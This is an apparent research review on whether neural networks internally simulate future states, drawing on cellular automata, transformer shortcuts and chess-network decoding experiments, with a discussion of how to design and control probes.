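Write aᵢ for the starting value of the cell at position i, with one prime for its value after one step and two primes for its value after two. Then:

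a′ᵢ = aᵢ₋₁ ⊕ aᵢ₊₁

a″ᵢ = a′ᵢ₋₁ ⊕ a′ᵢ₊₁ = (aᵢ₋₂ ⊕ aᵢ) ⊕ (aᵢ ⊕ aᵢ₊₂) = aᵢ₋₂ ⊕ aᵢ₊₂

The cell's own starting value appears twice, and any value XORed with itself gives 0, so it cancels. Two steps of Rule 90 are therefore one XOR of the cells two places away. Likewise, four steps are one XOR of the cells four places away, and eight steps are one XOR of the cells eight places away. A network trained on two steps could learn the two-step XOR directly. Its predictions would always be right, but its hidden states would never contain the middle row, so a decoder that found no middle row would be working correctly.

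Not every automaton allows this. *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy* (2013) calls an automaton computationally irreducible if the only way to know its state after n steps is to run it for n steps. *Empirical Encounters with Computational Irreducibility and Unpredictability* (2011) gives Rule 30, another automaton on a row of cells, as an example with no known shortcut. It also reports Israeli and Goldenfeld's finding that some irreducible automata have properties that can be predicted at a coarser level, where one cell stands in for several. A network that needed only such a property could predict it without the detailed grids, even if the automaton had no exact shortcut.

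Life has no cancellation like Rule 90's, because its rule depends on whether a cell has exactly two or three live neighbors. But a cell's next state depends only on the 3 by 3 block around it, and each cell in that block depends on its own 3 by 3 block, so the cell's state after two steps depends only on a 5 by 5 block of the starting grid. In principle, a network could learn the answer for every such block without computing the grid in between, and the same is true for any small, fixed number of steps, with a larger block for each added step.

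The computation needed to predict several steps directly, without working out the steps in between, grows very fast. *Cellular automata as convolutional neural networks* (Gilpin, 2020) showed that a convolutional network can represent any cellular automaton, and one of its constructions compares each neighbourhood with a stored template for every possible pattern. For one step, the neighbourhood is a 3 by 3 block, which has 2⁹ = 512 patterns. For two steps it is a 5 by 5 block with 2²⁵, or about 34 million, and for three steps it is a 7 by 7 block with about 563 trillion. A trained network might find a more compact method than a full list, but applying a 512-entry rule two or three times is an efficient solution, particularly for a network that runs the same layers at every step.

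Gilpin's other example for Life falls between these two extremes. It first extracts the state of the central cell and the number of live neighbours, then combines them. A hidden state partway through a step might therefore contain neighbour counts rather than live and dead cells, and a decoder trained on finished grids could easily decode it incorrectly.

Springer and Kenyon designed their networks so that information could travel only one cell per step. They argue that any such network that predicts several steps perfectly must have learned the underlying rule. This design prevents the network from using the whole 5 by 5 block in its first step, but it may not force the network to represent the second grid. The larger networks pass on several numbers per cell, so they could send forward details of each 3 by 3 block instead. Elser (2020), in *Reconstructing cellular automata rules from observations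 at nonconsecutive times*, points out that even a network that succeeds does not provide the one-step rule. His constraint-based method recovers both the rule and the unseen intermediate states from a single example, though he demonstrates it only on rows of cells.

### Shortcuts that trained networks learn

There is experimental evidence that networks take shortcuts when the task and the architecture allow them. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) studies machines that have a limited number of states and change state with each input. A light switch is one of the simplest. At each step someone either flips it or leaves it alone, and the task is to tell whether the light is on after 100 steps. A network can track the switch's position from step to step, or it can count the flips and check whether the total is odd, which a transformer can do in a single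 layer. If it counts, its hidden states contain a running total instead of the switch's successive positions.

Liu and colleagues proved that, for machines in general, a transformer can handle T inputs with a number of layers that grows only with the logarithm of T. The transformer combines the changes that inputs cause instead of following the machine from state to state. It can combine inputs 1 and 2 into their joint effect on any starting state, and a later layer can then combine that effect with the joint effect of inputs 3 and 4. Liu and colleagues also trained transformers of 1 to 16 layers on 19 machines, with sequences of 100 inputs. For every machine, the best of 20 training runs at a suitable depth passed 99% accuracy, so the networks must have found some solution that uses far fewer layers than steps.

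Liu and colleagues did not fully work out how these networks compute their answers, but they tested the counting explanation for the light switch by varying the number of flips. The transformers made more errors on numbers of flips that were rare in training, as they would if they were counting. An LSTM, which processes the inputs in order, stayed at 100% accuracy.

Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, studied such networks with probes and activation patching. Their transformers received a sequence of up to 100 reshufflings of three or five objects and had to give the order of the objects after each one. The researchers first worked out what probe results each possible method would produce. If the network applied the reshufflings one after another, the longest sequence on which a probe finds the correct order should grow by one reshuffling per layer. If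 it combined neighbouring reshufflings in pairs, then pairs of pairs, that length should double with each layer.

Li and colleagues found doubling in both the probes and the patching, across two families of language models, but no evidence of step-by-step simulation. Some of the networks also computed early whether the final order was an even or odd number of swaps away from the start, then filled in the rest by combining. Li and colleagues caution that these patterns are necessary signs of each method but do not prove that the network uses it.

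With eight reshufflings, for example, the hidden state at the eighth position contains the joint effect of the seventh and eighth after one layer. After two layers it contains the effect of the last four, and after three layers the effect of all eight, which gives the final order. The network doesn't use the order after seven reshufflings to compute this, although it computes that order separately as its output for the seventh position. A decoder trained to draw orders of objects would therefore have no order to draw at the eighth position until after the third layer.

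Reshufflings suit this method because two of them combine into a single reshuffling, which takes no more room to store. Two Life steps combine into a rule on 5 by 5 blocks, which is much larger than the one-step rule. Wichers and colleagues also used a recurrent network, whereas the networks that took shortcuts were transformers with different weights in each layer. Using a recurrent network on Life makes step-by-step simulation about as likely as it can be.

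### Transformers that predict automata several steps ahead

*Learning Elementary Cellular Automata with Transformers* (Burtsev, 2024) also tests a transformer on automata, but ones where easy shortcuts are mostly unavailable. Each automaton is a row of 20 cells, and each cell's next state depends on five cells. The rule for each example was chosen at random from about 4.3 billion possible rules, and none of the test rules occurred in training. The transformer received ten successive rows and had to infer the rule and predict a later row.

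The transformer got 96% of the cells right when it predicted the next row, 80% when it had to skip one row and predict the one after, and less than 75% when it had to skip two or three. Burtsev then varied the training. A transformer trained to output all four following rows together reached 95% on the second row but only about 75% on the third and fourth. One trained to output the rule along with the target row reached 91% on the second row and about 85% on the later ones. Even when he supplied the rule in the input, accuracy dropped to about 75% from the third row on, so inferring the rule could not have been the only difficulty.

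Predicting one row ahead took at least 2 layers, and predicting two, three and four rows ahead took at least 4, 7 and 10. This is roughly what one would expect if the network computed the rows one after another, using two or three layers for each. But these figures come from the transformers that had to output all four rows and so had to compute the intermediate rows anyway. They do not establish that a network trained only on the last row would do the same.

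*Beyond Memorization* continues this work but counts a prediction as correct only if every cell in the row is right. A four-layer transformer reached 95% accuracy on the next row, 40% on the second, and below 25% on the third and fourth. Adding layers improved accuracy, but widening them hardly helped. Accuracy on the third row kept improving up to about 12 layers, while accuracy on the fourth stayed poor even with 16. In contrast to Burtsev's result, training the network to also predict the rule did not improve its predictions of later rows. Training it to write out each intermediate row before the next one brought accuracy above 90% for all four rows.

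Writing out the intermediate rows should have helped much less if these networks could easily have formed them internally. *Beyond Memorization* suggests that the model has difficulty learning a hidden representation of them. A network trained to predict a state several steps away may therefore fail at the task instead of developing internal copies of the states in between.

### Probes for intermediate automaton states

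None of this work on rows of cells decodes the hidden states to look for the skipped rows. Two studies from 2026 probe transformers trained on automata, but they look for other things. *Spatial Induction Heads* trains linear probes at every stage of the network to predict the neighbourhood that determines a cell and the likely value of the next cell. Both targets concern the step the network is currently computing, not later states of the automaton.

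Gray (2026), in *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, examined a two-layer transformer on Rule 150, in which a cell becomes the XOR of itself and its two neighbours. A linear probe could partly recover the neighbours' values after the first layer, but it could recover the XOR only after the second, where its accuracy rose from chance to 98.4%. The logit lens was 0 to 3% accurate before the second layer and 100% accurate after it. The first layer therefore gathers the neighbours' values, and the new row can't be decoded until the end of the step. Gray also trained the network over four successive steps, but fed each predicted row back in as the next input, so the intermediate rows were outputs rather than hidden states.

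*Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) uses probe targets that would suit the Life networks better, although its own task is a chain of arithmetic steps. It probes every layer and position for the current state, the next state, the final answer and each of the inputs. Similar probes, applied to a Life network trained without the autoencoder loss, could separate two explanations for the score of 0.56. If a linear probe recovered the second grid from h₁ where the decoder failed, h₁ would contain that grid in another format. If the probe recovered only the first and fourth grids, the network would probably be skipping the second.

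## The chess experiment and its negative result

Wichers and colleagues mention chess in a single sentence of their paper, reporting that the idea did not work on a larger network trained on the game. According to the accompanying post, the researchers took a trained AlphaZero-style network, left its weights unchanged, and trained only a decoder to look for future positions in the intermediate layers.

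### A decoder with two targets

*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) describes the layout of one such system, DeepMind's own chess network. The position passes through 20 layers, each of which outputs 256 numbers per square, or 16,384 in all. From the second layer on, each layer adds what it computes to its input, as in GPT-2. After the last layer, the network splits into two branches, called heads, one for the move probabilities and one for the estimated result of the game.

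The researchers trained their decoder D on two hidden states. One was the output of the first convolutional layer, and the other was the output of the last layer before the split:

D(h_first) → the current board
D(h_last) → the board after the move that the network predicts

Both targets are easy to obtain by running the network and playing its move on a board. The researchers then applied the same decoder to the layers in between, with and without the adversarial loss.

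To match the first-layer target, the decoder only has to copy the position. To match the last-layer target, it has to draw a piece on a new square. It could do this by reading the old position and the chosen move from the hidden state and combining them itself, even if the network never represents the resulting position. In a middle layer, the decoder could likewise produce a picture of the board after one legal move by combining the position with a move to which the network was merely giving some probability. Any policy network has to represent candidate moves, because they are its output. A picture that also included the opponent's reply would be much better evidence of look-ahead.

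### What the decoder drew

The middle layers did not consistently decode to boards reachable by a legal move. Without the adversarial loss, the decoder often produced the current position with pieces added or missing, apparently at random. In one example, a rook disappeared and a queen appeared. Some layers decoded to legal queen moves, but not reliably. Adding the adversarial loss made no noticeable difference.

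The resemblance to the current position is expected, given the architecture. McGrath and colleagues point out that the network needs the locations of the pieces throughout, since it must put its probability on legal moves. They measured how each number in the network varied with the pieces on the board over 1.4 million positions from grandmaster games. One number responded to enemy pawns in the centre at all 20 layers.

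Other numbers changed their meaning from layer to layer. One responded first to an enemy bishop in the centre, then to an enemy pawn on e4, and finally to a knight on c3 that attacks e4. A decoder that had learned from the first layer to draw a bishop when this number was high could draw one from a later layer when the position had none. Such errors might account for many of the stray pieces, though nobody has checked this for the network in the decoding experiment.

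The researchers published example boards but no success rate. They did not report how many positions they tried, what share of layers produced a legal move, or how often a legal move would appear by chance.

A baseline matters more in chess than in Life because successive positions are so alike. An ordinary move changes two squares, the one the piece leaves and the one it lands on, so the current board agrees with the next one on 62 of 64 squares, or 96.9%. The rule used for Life accepted a match at 95%, and under that rule a decoder that copied the input would have succeeded at every layer.

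The share of correct squares is also a poor measure because it can be high even when the decoded board gets the move wrong. In *RePAIR*, Koller, Fürnkranz and Bertram (2026) trained a network to fill in missing positions from chess games. With 80% of the positions hidden, their better versions got about 93% of squares right. That still leaves four or five squares wrong, which is more than an ordinary move changes. Guessing that every square is empty gets at least 50%, because a board never holds more than 32 pieces. It would be more useful to check only the squares where the decoded board differs from the current one, and to compare how often those differences make up a legal move with how often the same number of randomly placed differences would.

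### The queen pictures

The legal queen moves are the only sign of success in the experiment, and some of them could have appeared by chance. Suppose a queen can reach 12 of 40 empty squares. A stray queen drawn on a random empty square would then land on a reachable one 30% of the time. Across 20 layers, each with its own random stray queen, at least one would almost certainly look like a legal move. Several at once would be harder to dismiss as chance, because five stray queens on the same board would all land on reachable squares only about 0.1% of the time.

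If the pattern is real, it may show where the queen can move now rather than a future position the network has computed. This is conjecture, but two findings by McGrath and colleagues make it plausible. In the first layer, they found numbers that were high when either a bishop or a queen was on a particular square, and others that were high for a rook or a queen. A decoder could learn to recognise a queen when both are high. McGrath and colleagues also split each layer's activity into 36 recurring patterns, some of which marked squares that pieces could reach along a diagonal. In the first layer, these diagonal patterns covered moves of at most three squares. Longer moves appeared only in later layers, because each convolution passes information only between adjacent squares.

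The later layers might mark reachable squares with some of the same numbers that the first layer uses for pieces. If so, the decoder would show queens on squares the queen could move to, even if the network had not computed any position after the move.

This conjecture would be easy to test. If a pawn blocked the queen's path, the extra queens beyond it should disappear. The decoder should also sometimes draw a queen on a square that both a bishop and a rook can reach, even when there is no queen on the board. That would be stronger evidence, because an imagined position would not contain that queen unless a pawn had promoted.

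### How the chess test differed from the Life test

The chess experiment changed nearly every condition that had helped the decoder in Life. The table compares it with the Life networks that predicted a later grid, which were the most successful.

| | Life | Chess |
|---|---|---|
| Did training shape the format of the hidden states? | Yes, through the autoencoder loss | No, the network was already trained and its weights stayed fixed |
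| Do successive steps share weights? | Yes | No, each layer has its own |
| Do researchers know the true intermediate states? | Yes, from the rules | No |
| How many futures are there? | One | Many, depending on both players' choices |
| Does the task force the network to simulate? | Not strictly, but repeating the rule is an efficient solution | Not known |

The missing autoencoder loss is particularly important because Life networks trained without it scored little more than half as high. Those with separate weights for each step scored even lower. The chess network had neither the autoencoder loss nor shared weights. The adversarial loss also failed to help the Life networks that lacked the autoencoder loss, so its failure in chess is unsurprising.

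The number of possible futures also makes decoding harder. At 25 legal moves per turn, a rough estimate used by McGrath and colleagues, there are 625 possible lines two moves ahead and 15,625 three moves ahead. A Life network has only one second grid to represent, while a chess network that searched could follow only some of these lines and might drop one before the next layer.

It is also less clear that a chess network has to represent future states. Springer and Kenyon chose Life as a model of tasks in which a network must learn an update rule and apply it through hidden steps. A chess network instead learns to predict the result of a search. *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, a study of the Go program Leela Zero, leaves open whether a network trained this way has to search internally.

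### How much the failure counts against search

The researchers concluded that either the network does not search or their method failed to find the search. How strongly the result favors the first explanation depends on how often the method would detect a real search. Suppose the method produces a convincing future board 2% of the time when the network does no searching. If it would detect a real search 90% of the time, a failure is nearly ten times as likely without search as with it (0.98 / 0.10). If it would detect a real search only 10% of the time, a failure is about 1.1 times as likely (0.98 / 0.90), which is almost no evidence against search. Nobody has measured this detection rate for a chess network.

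One way to test whether the decoder can detect planning is to run it on a network built to search. MuZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaZero, is suitable because its tree search moves through hidden states instead of boards. Each imagined hidden state follows from a known series of moves, so the researcher knows which board it ought to represent. The decoder should be trained only on hidden states of real positions, with the network's weights fixed, and then used to decode the imagined ones. If it recovered the correct boards, its failure in the chess experiment would be stronger evidence that the chess network wasn't planning. Otherwise, the decoder could easily fail in the same way on a chess network that was searching.

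In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) decoded MuZero's imagined positions in Go and Gomoku and found that the boards stayed readable for a few imagined moves. But they trained the decoder together with the network, and partly on imagined positions, so their result does not show whether such positions can be decoded from a frozen network.

*Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion* (2025) describes a chess model that could serve as a test for decoders. The model is trained to output the current move along with the moves and positions that follow. Since it has to produce future boards, a decoder that could not find them in its hidden states would be a poor tool for finding them in AlphaZero.

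### Rival explanations and how to separate them

The same disappointing pictures could come from at least five causes, some of which may operate together.

The decoder fails on unfamiliar hidden states. It was trained only on the first and last layers, so its drawings from the middle layers may be wrong whatever the network is doing. Guei and colleagues saw similar errors when they gave their fully trained MuZero networks positions from the earliest training games, which those networks no longer encountered. Their decoder drew blurry stones that were not on the board.

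To test for this, a researcher could change the best line of play while changing the board very little. *Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models* (Razlighi, Mahdavi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) gives a suitable pair of positions. In the first, White's best move is a rook sacrifice that forces mate in three. The second adds a white bishop on c3, and White can instead mate in one with the queen. If the extra pieces in the decoded boards came from an imagined line, they should change between these positions, and change less after an equally small change to the board that keeps the best line the same. If the extra pieces were decoder errors, how much they change should not depend on whether the best line has changed.

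**Several lines may overlap in one hidden state.** Decoding such a state would produce a mixed picture, and models that draw boards do produce mixed pictures. In one of the gaps that Koller and colleagues asked their network to fill, White had moved two knights in an unknown order, and the network drew each knight on its new square with equal probability. Razlighi and colleagues trained a video model to draw a line of play. Before the model had settled between two first moves, the first board it imagined blended the outcomes of both, and as one move faded, so did its board. *Understanding the Learned Look-Ahead Behavior of Chess Neural Networks* also reports evidence that Leela's policy network considers several sequences of moves.

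If overlap is the problem, the decoder should do better when there is only one line to consider, such as a check with a single legal reply followed by mate. When the network splits its probability between two moves, the decoder should show both resulting boards faintly, with the board from the likelier move showing more strongly.

The network may represent only fragments of future positions, never whole boards. To find a mate, it may only need to represent that a rook will land on h4, not where the pawns on the other side will be. Consistent with this, Jenner and colleagues found that information about future moves in Leela is concentrated on particular squares. A board decoder has to predict all 64 squares, so it would fill in the rest with guesses or copies of the current board.

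Probes for single squares could find such fragments if the controls are good. Razlighi and colleagues ran this kind of test on an image model they had trained to mark the best move on a picture of the board. Their probe ranked the squares by how likely each was to belong to the opponent's reply, and they scored the ranking by average precision, which is 100% when the correct squares come first. They left out the squares of the model's own move because the opponent often recaptures there, so the probe could have scored well by detecting the move the model was marking.

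The probe scored 47.8% at predicting the reply to the first move when it received the model's hidden states, and 40.9% when it received only a description of the board and the correct first move. The hidden states therefore added 6.9 points, far less than a comparison with chance (2.7%) would suggest. For the move after the reply, they added 5.7 points. These modest gains show that a network trained to output one move can hold some information about the two moves after it.

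One could test whether the network stores whole future boards or only fragments of them by comparing probe results on squares that matter to the line with results on squares that change during the line but don't affect the outcome. If the probes beat their controls only on the squares that matter, the network does not store a complete future position.

**The network does no internal search.** It may choose moves by recognising patterns in the current position, or follow one line of play without comparing it with others. *Evidence against Learned Search in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* responds to the work of Jenner and colleagues and argues against search in such networks.

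Activation patching can test whether the network compares lines, whatever the format of its hidden states. The test uses a position in which a tempting capture fails because of one enemy reply, and a nearly identical position in which that reply no longer works. The experimenter takes the hidden-state values for the empty square where the replying piece would land and copies them from the second position into the first. If the network had rejected the capture by examining the reply, the patch should make the capture more likely. If such patches had no effect across many positions and layers, that would be real evidence that the network does not compare lines. McGrath and colleagues warn that altering hidden-state values can push a network into states it never normally reaches and make its later computation incoherent, which is a further reason to keep the two positions very similar.

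**The network searches in another format.** MuZero shows that search does not require hidden states that resemble boards. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020) explains that the ordinary version is trained only to predict future rewards, values and move probabilities, not to reproduce future positions.

A researcher could test whether the network stores future positions in another format by training a separate decoder for each middle layer to predict the position a strong engine expects three moves later. The control would be the same decoder given only the current board and the network's chosen move. If the layer's decoder predicted the later moves and the rest of the board more accurately than the control, the network would hold a complete future position that the original decoder could not read. This test would still miss a plan that does not specify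 a position. The researchers favoured that possibility, and suggested that a chess network might plan in terms of aims such as attacking on the kingside.

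## Why an abstract plan would not decode into a board

The researchers who ran the chess experiment compare abstract planning to how a person plans a day, thinking of making breakfast and driving to work without imagining every object along the way. If a chess network plans in similarly coarse terms, a board decoder could miss the plan.

The argument has four steps:

1. To choose a good move, a network needs a detailed input that includes the exact square of every piece.
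2. To plan, it can use coarser terms, such as an attack on the kingside.
3. Training will lead it to plan in the coarser terms.
4. A board decoder cannot produce a board from them.

### Whether a chess plan can be coarse

Choosing a move requires knowing exact positions, both the current one and the imagined ones that could follow, because one misplaced pawn can turn a winning move into a blunder. In the puzzle where White gives up a knight on g6 and then plays a rook to h4, the rook gives mate only if the black king has no free square and no black piece can capture the rook or block its path. A coarse plan such as "attack the kingside" can suggest moves to consider, including the winning knight move, but it describes many losing moves equally well, so it can't confirm that the sacrifice works.

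Coarse plans make more sense in quiet positions. A player can aim to put a rook on an open file without knowing where every pawn will be ten moves later. A chess network also receives the current position before each move, so it can leave the details of a long plan until they matter. Coarse planning is therefore plausible in some positions but unlikely to be enough in others.

### Whether training favours coarse plans

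The claim that training leads to coarse plans has the least support. AlphaZero's training loss does not directly penalize detail in the hidden states, so a network that represents a whole future board, including a pawn that makes no difference, can have the same loss as one that leaves the pawn out. The same holds for MuZero, whose predicted states only have to lead to the right rewards, values and moves, a property called value equivalence.

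A hidden state also has room for many boards. Each square is empty or holds one of 12 kinds of piece, so describing a board takes at most 64 × log₂ 13, or about 237 bits. A layer of DeepMind's chess network outputs 16,384 numbers. If each number reliably carried one bit, that hidden state could hold 69 boards.

Keeping detail may even be easier than removing it. Each layer adds to its input, so information about the current position persists unless a later layer cancels it. To represent the position after an ordinary move, the network would only need to add the changes to two squares.

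A network can reach an answer as abstract as "dog" while keeping every pixel of its input. *i-RevNet* (2018) describes an image classifier built so that its input can be recovered exactly from its last convolutional layer, and it is as accurate on photographs as ordinary networks with a similar number of layers. Ordinary networks don't guarantee that the input can be recovered. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) points out that language models contain operations that can map different inputs to the same output, but argues that the models are still invertible on the inputs they actually receive. Both results concern only the input, so a network could still keep the current board in full and represent the future only in outline.

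A better argument for coarse plans is that a network's computation is limited. A network with 20 layers has to work out the consequences of a move before its last layer. If it tracked only the squares around the enemy king, it might have enough capacity left to examine a second line of play. This is plausible, but the researchers offered no evidence that training leads networks to plan this way.

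### Four meanings of "abstract"

Whether a board decoder has to fail depends on what makes the plan abstract.

The network may discard details it doesn't use. Its hidden state might specify that a rook will reach the d-file but not which square, because nothing the network computes depends on the square. A board decoder then has to guess the square, spread the rook's probability over several squares, or leave the rook out.

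The network may also store a future position in full detail but in a different format. For example, it could store a list of changes, such as "the rook leaves h1 and arrives on h4". Together with the current board, this list determines all 64 squares. A decoder trained on whole boards might then output the current position with a few stray pieces. The chess decoder produced roughly this, although decoder errors could have the same result.

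Encrypted text is a more extreme case of the same thing. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) notes that decrypting a text increases the information that a reader can use. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give a measure that captures this. For a future board B and a hidden state h, it is

I_V(h → B) = H_V(B) − H_V(B | h)

V is the set of prediction methods available to the observer. The first term on the right is the uncertainty about B that remains when the observer uses the best method in V without h, and the second is the uncertainty that remains with h. If V contains only decoders suited to the input format, the difference between the two terms may be almost zero even when h encodes a future board in another format. With a larger V, the observer could decode the whole board from the same hidden state.

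A third possibility is that the network represents several possible futures at once. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) gives an example in which layer 8 of Leela's policy network assigns three moves probabilities of 50.5%, 23.4% and 21.7%. By the final layer, the move at 23.4% has risen to 92.9%. These are move probabilities, so they do not show that layer 8 contains three boards, but a network that did represent the board after each move might hold all three together.

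Whether a better decoder could separate overlaid boards depends on how the network combines them. Suppose that in one line White's queen goes from d1 to h5 while the rook stays on e1, and in another the queen stays on d1 while the rook goes to e8. If the hidden state only averages the two boards, it contains half a queen on each of d1 and h5 and half a rook on each of e1 and e8. The average would be the same if one line moved both pieces and the other moved neither, so no decoder could recover which queen square goes with which rook square. If the network keeps the lines in separate sets of numbers, a decoder with a separate output for each line could recover both.

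Finally, the plan may consist of subgoals that skip time steps. A network might represent a target position five moves ahead but none of the positions in between. Even if this position were complete and in the input format, the decoded board would not be one legal move away from the current one, so a check for legal moves would count it as a failure. Three ordinary moves can change six squares, which might look like pieces appearing and vanishing at random. In Life, Wichers and colleagues could allow for skipped steps by comparing each picture with every intermediate grid. In chess, a researcher could compare decoded boards with positions that arise later when the network plays out the game against itself.

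| What makes the plan abstract | What a board decoder returns | Whether a better decoder could help |
|---|---|---|
| The hidden state omits details | A blur, a gap or a guess | No, though it could show which details are missing |
| The details are in another code | Noise, or the current board with errors | Yes, if it learns the code |
| Several futures share one hidden state | A mixture of boards | Yes, if the hidden state keeps them separable |
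| The plan skips time steps | A board from further ahead, or fragments of one | Yes, or a better test of the existing pictures |

"Attack the kingside" would probably combine omitted details with skipped steps. Only the omission of details makes decoding impossible in principle.

### The rook that vanishes

Suppose a network plans to bring a rook to the d-file and its hidden state fits four future boards equally well. The boards differ only in whether the rook is on d1, d2, d3 or d4. The decoder outputs a number between 0 and 1 for "white rook" on each square.

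If the decoder outputs x for one of these four squares, its expected squared error there is

¼(1 − x)² + ¾x²

The expected error is smallest at x = 0.25. Drawing a quarter of a rook on each of the four squares gives a total expected error of 0.75, compared with 1 for leaving the rook out and 1.5 for drawing a whole rook on one of the squares. A decoder trained on squared error therefore learns to draw four faint rooks.

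If the researcher then rounds each number at 0.5, as Wichers and colleagues did for Life, the 0.25 on each of the rook's four possible squares becomes 0, and the decoded board has no rook. Choosing the most likely content of each square has the same effect, because each of the four is empty with probability 0.75. The decoded board still matches the true one on 63 of 64 squares, or 98.4%, so it would pass the 95% standard used for Life despite missing the piece the plan is about.

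An adversarial loss would teach the decoder to avoid faint rooks, as it does with grey cells in Life. The decoder might then draw a whole rook on d3, which would be right a quarter of the time, even though nothing in the hidden state favors d3 over the other squares. It might also leave the rook out, since many real positions have no white rook on the d-file. Decoding the same hidden state again would produce the same picture, which could make the choice look meaningful. Training several decoders from different random weights is a more useful check. If they put the rook on different squares, the hidden state probably doesn't determine the square. Agreement wouldn't show that it does, because the decoders may all have learned that rooks are most often on d1.

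A larger or better-trained decoder could not find the right square either. This follows from the data-processing inequality, a basic result in information theory:

I(B; h) ≥ I(B; D(h))

I(B; h) is the mutual information between the future board B and the hidden state h, the average number of bits by which knowing h reduces uncertainty about B. D(h) is the picture that the decoder computes from h. The inequality means that the picture can't contain more information about the future board than the hidden state does. In the example, h leaves four equally likely boards, which is log₂ 4 = 2 bits of uncertainty. All four boards go with the same hidden state, so the decoder receives the same numbers and produces the same picture in each case. Any picture computed from h therefore also leaves at least 2 bits of uncertainty.

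The inequality sets no such limit if the hidden state stores the details in another code. The hidden state then contains all the information about the board, but the decoder fails to recover it. The same is true if the hidden state holds overlaid futures that remain separable, or complete positions from several moves ahead.

### Decoders that work out the plan themselves

A decoder has to be flexible enough to undo whatever recoding the network uses. Two networks can produce the same outputs with different hidden states, and Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, use this fact to derive how flexible a probe should be. They prove that, under some technical conditions, the last hidden states of two such networks differ only by an affine map, h → Ah + b, where A is an invertible matrix. They argue that a probe family should be able to give the same answers before and after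 such a map. Among probe families of limited capacity, only polynomials up to some fixed degree meet this requirement. Linear probes have degree 1, and degree-2 probes can also multiply pairs of hidden-state numbers.

Multiplication might matter if, for example, two numbers in a hidden state are each either +1 or −1, and a square will be occupied when they are equal. No weighted sum of the two numbers separates occupied squares from empty ones, but their product does. On a language task that depends on agreement between words, Lee and Kondor's degree-2 probes scored 16.8 to 20.0 percentage points higher than linear ones. Their theorem applies to the final layer, so it does not guarantee that a chess network's imagined boards differ from its input format by an affine map.

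More flexible probes create the opposite problem, because a probe strong enough to undo any recoding may also be strong enough to compute the plan from the current position. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, show how serious this is. Suppose a network gives every input s a different hidden state h. Computing h from s cannot add information about a property T, and neither can recovering s from h. By the data-processing inequality, the two must contain the same amount:

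I(T; h) = I(T; s)

In chess, T could be the best line of play. The position determines that line, so a hidden state that preserves the position contains complete information about it, even if the network has random weights and has computed nothing about the line. A perfect decoder would recover the right future board from any network that preserves the position.

Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers who want to measure information should use the most accurate probe available. They suggest that future work should instead study how easily a probe can extract a property, but don't offer a way to measure this. Ease of extraction is what matters for detecting planning. If a small probe finds the rook's mating square from a middle layer but not from the current board, the network has probably done some of the calculation.

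*Probing the Latent World* (2026) uses the term "attribution problem" for the difficulty of separating a probe's contribution from the network's. Intervening on the network does not necessarily solve this problem. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), Sutter, Minder and colleagues studied a test of whether a network implements a particular algorithm. The researcher trains a reversible map that recodes the hidden state, then replaces the part that should hold one of the algorithm's variables with the same part from another input. The researcher then converts the result back and runs the rest of the network. The network passes if its output changes as the algorithm predicts.

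Sutter and colleagues prove that with an unrestricted map, any network that solves a task can pass this test for any algorithm that solves the same task. The proof assumes, among other things, that no layer loses information about the input. In practice, even networks that could not do the task passed. One task was to complete a sentence about two people with the name of the person who receives something. Language models with random weights matched the chosen algorithm 100% of the time when the map was non-linear. On a simpler task about whether pairs of inputs are equal, a small random network reached over 80%.

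Those perfect scores did not carry over to test sentences with names absent from the map's training data, where the match was poor. A researcher could test a chess decoder in a similar way, by training it on one kind of puzzle, such as mates by a rook, and testing it on another, such as mates by a queen. A drop in accuracy would suggest that the decoder had learned patterns specific to the training puzzles rather than a general code for future positions.

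### Controls for a probe's strength

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measure how much a probe can learn by itself. They trained probes to label each word with its part of speech from the hidden states of a language model called ELMo. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. The model could not have learned these labels, so a probe could predict them only by memorising them. The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity:

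selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The probe with 1,000 hidden units gained only 0.1 points on the real task but could memorise far more random labels. Reducing it to 10 units made it much more selective with almost no loss of accuracy. *Understanding AI from the Inside* explains that when a probe has low selectivity, high accuracy cannot show whether it used the structure of the hidden states.

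A control has to rule out the specific shortcut a probe could take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predicts from a hidden state whether transplanting it will help a language model reach the right answer. States from early in the model's written reasoning help more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting how early a state occurs. One of the controls therefore shuffles the real labels among states from the same point in the reasoning. All 50 probes in the main analysis did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones.

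A chess version could shuffle the third moves among puzzles that have the same first move. A probe that predicted the third move only from the first would do about as well on the shuffled moves as on the real ones. But the test would not rule out a probe that works out the mate by itself, which would also score much higher on the real moves because only those follow from the position.

A network with random weights, the control that Jenner and colleagues used, is a better check on calculation because it preserves much of the information about the position without having learned chess. Accuracy alone can mislead here too. In Hewitt and Liang's experiments, a linear probe labelled parts of speech with almost the same accuracy from ELMo's second layer (96.6%) as from an untrained layer (96.3%), but selectivity was 31.4 for the trained layer and 20.6 for the untrained one. Hewitt and Liang infer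 that the probe on the untrained layer relied more on recognising individual words.

Pimentel and colleagues object that selectivity penalises memorisation, which is part of knowing a language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found a probe that was 74.48% accurate on random labels, which would make it the least selective of those compared, although other experiments in the paper suggested the opposite. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how compactly a probe can encode the labels given the hidden states, which accounts for the effort a probe needs as well as its accuracy.

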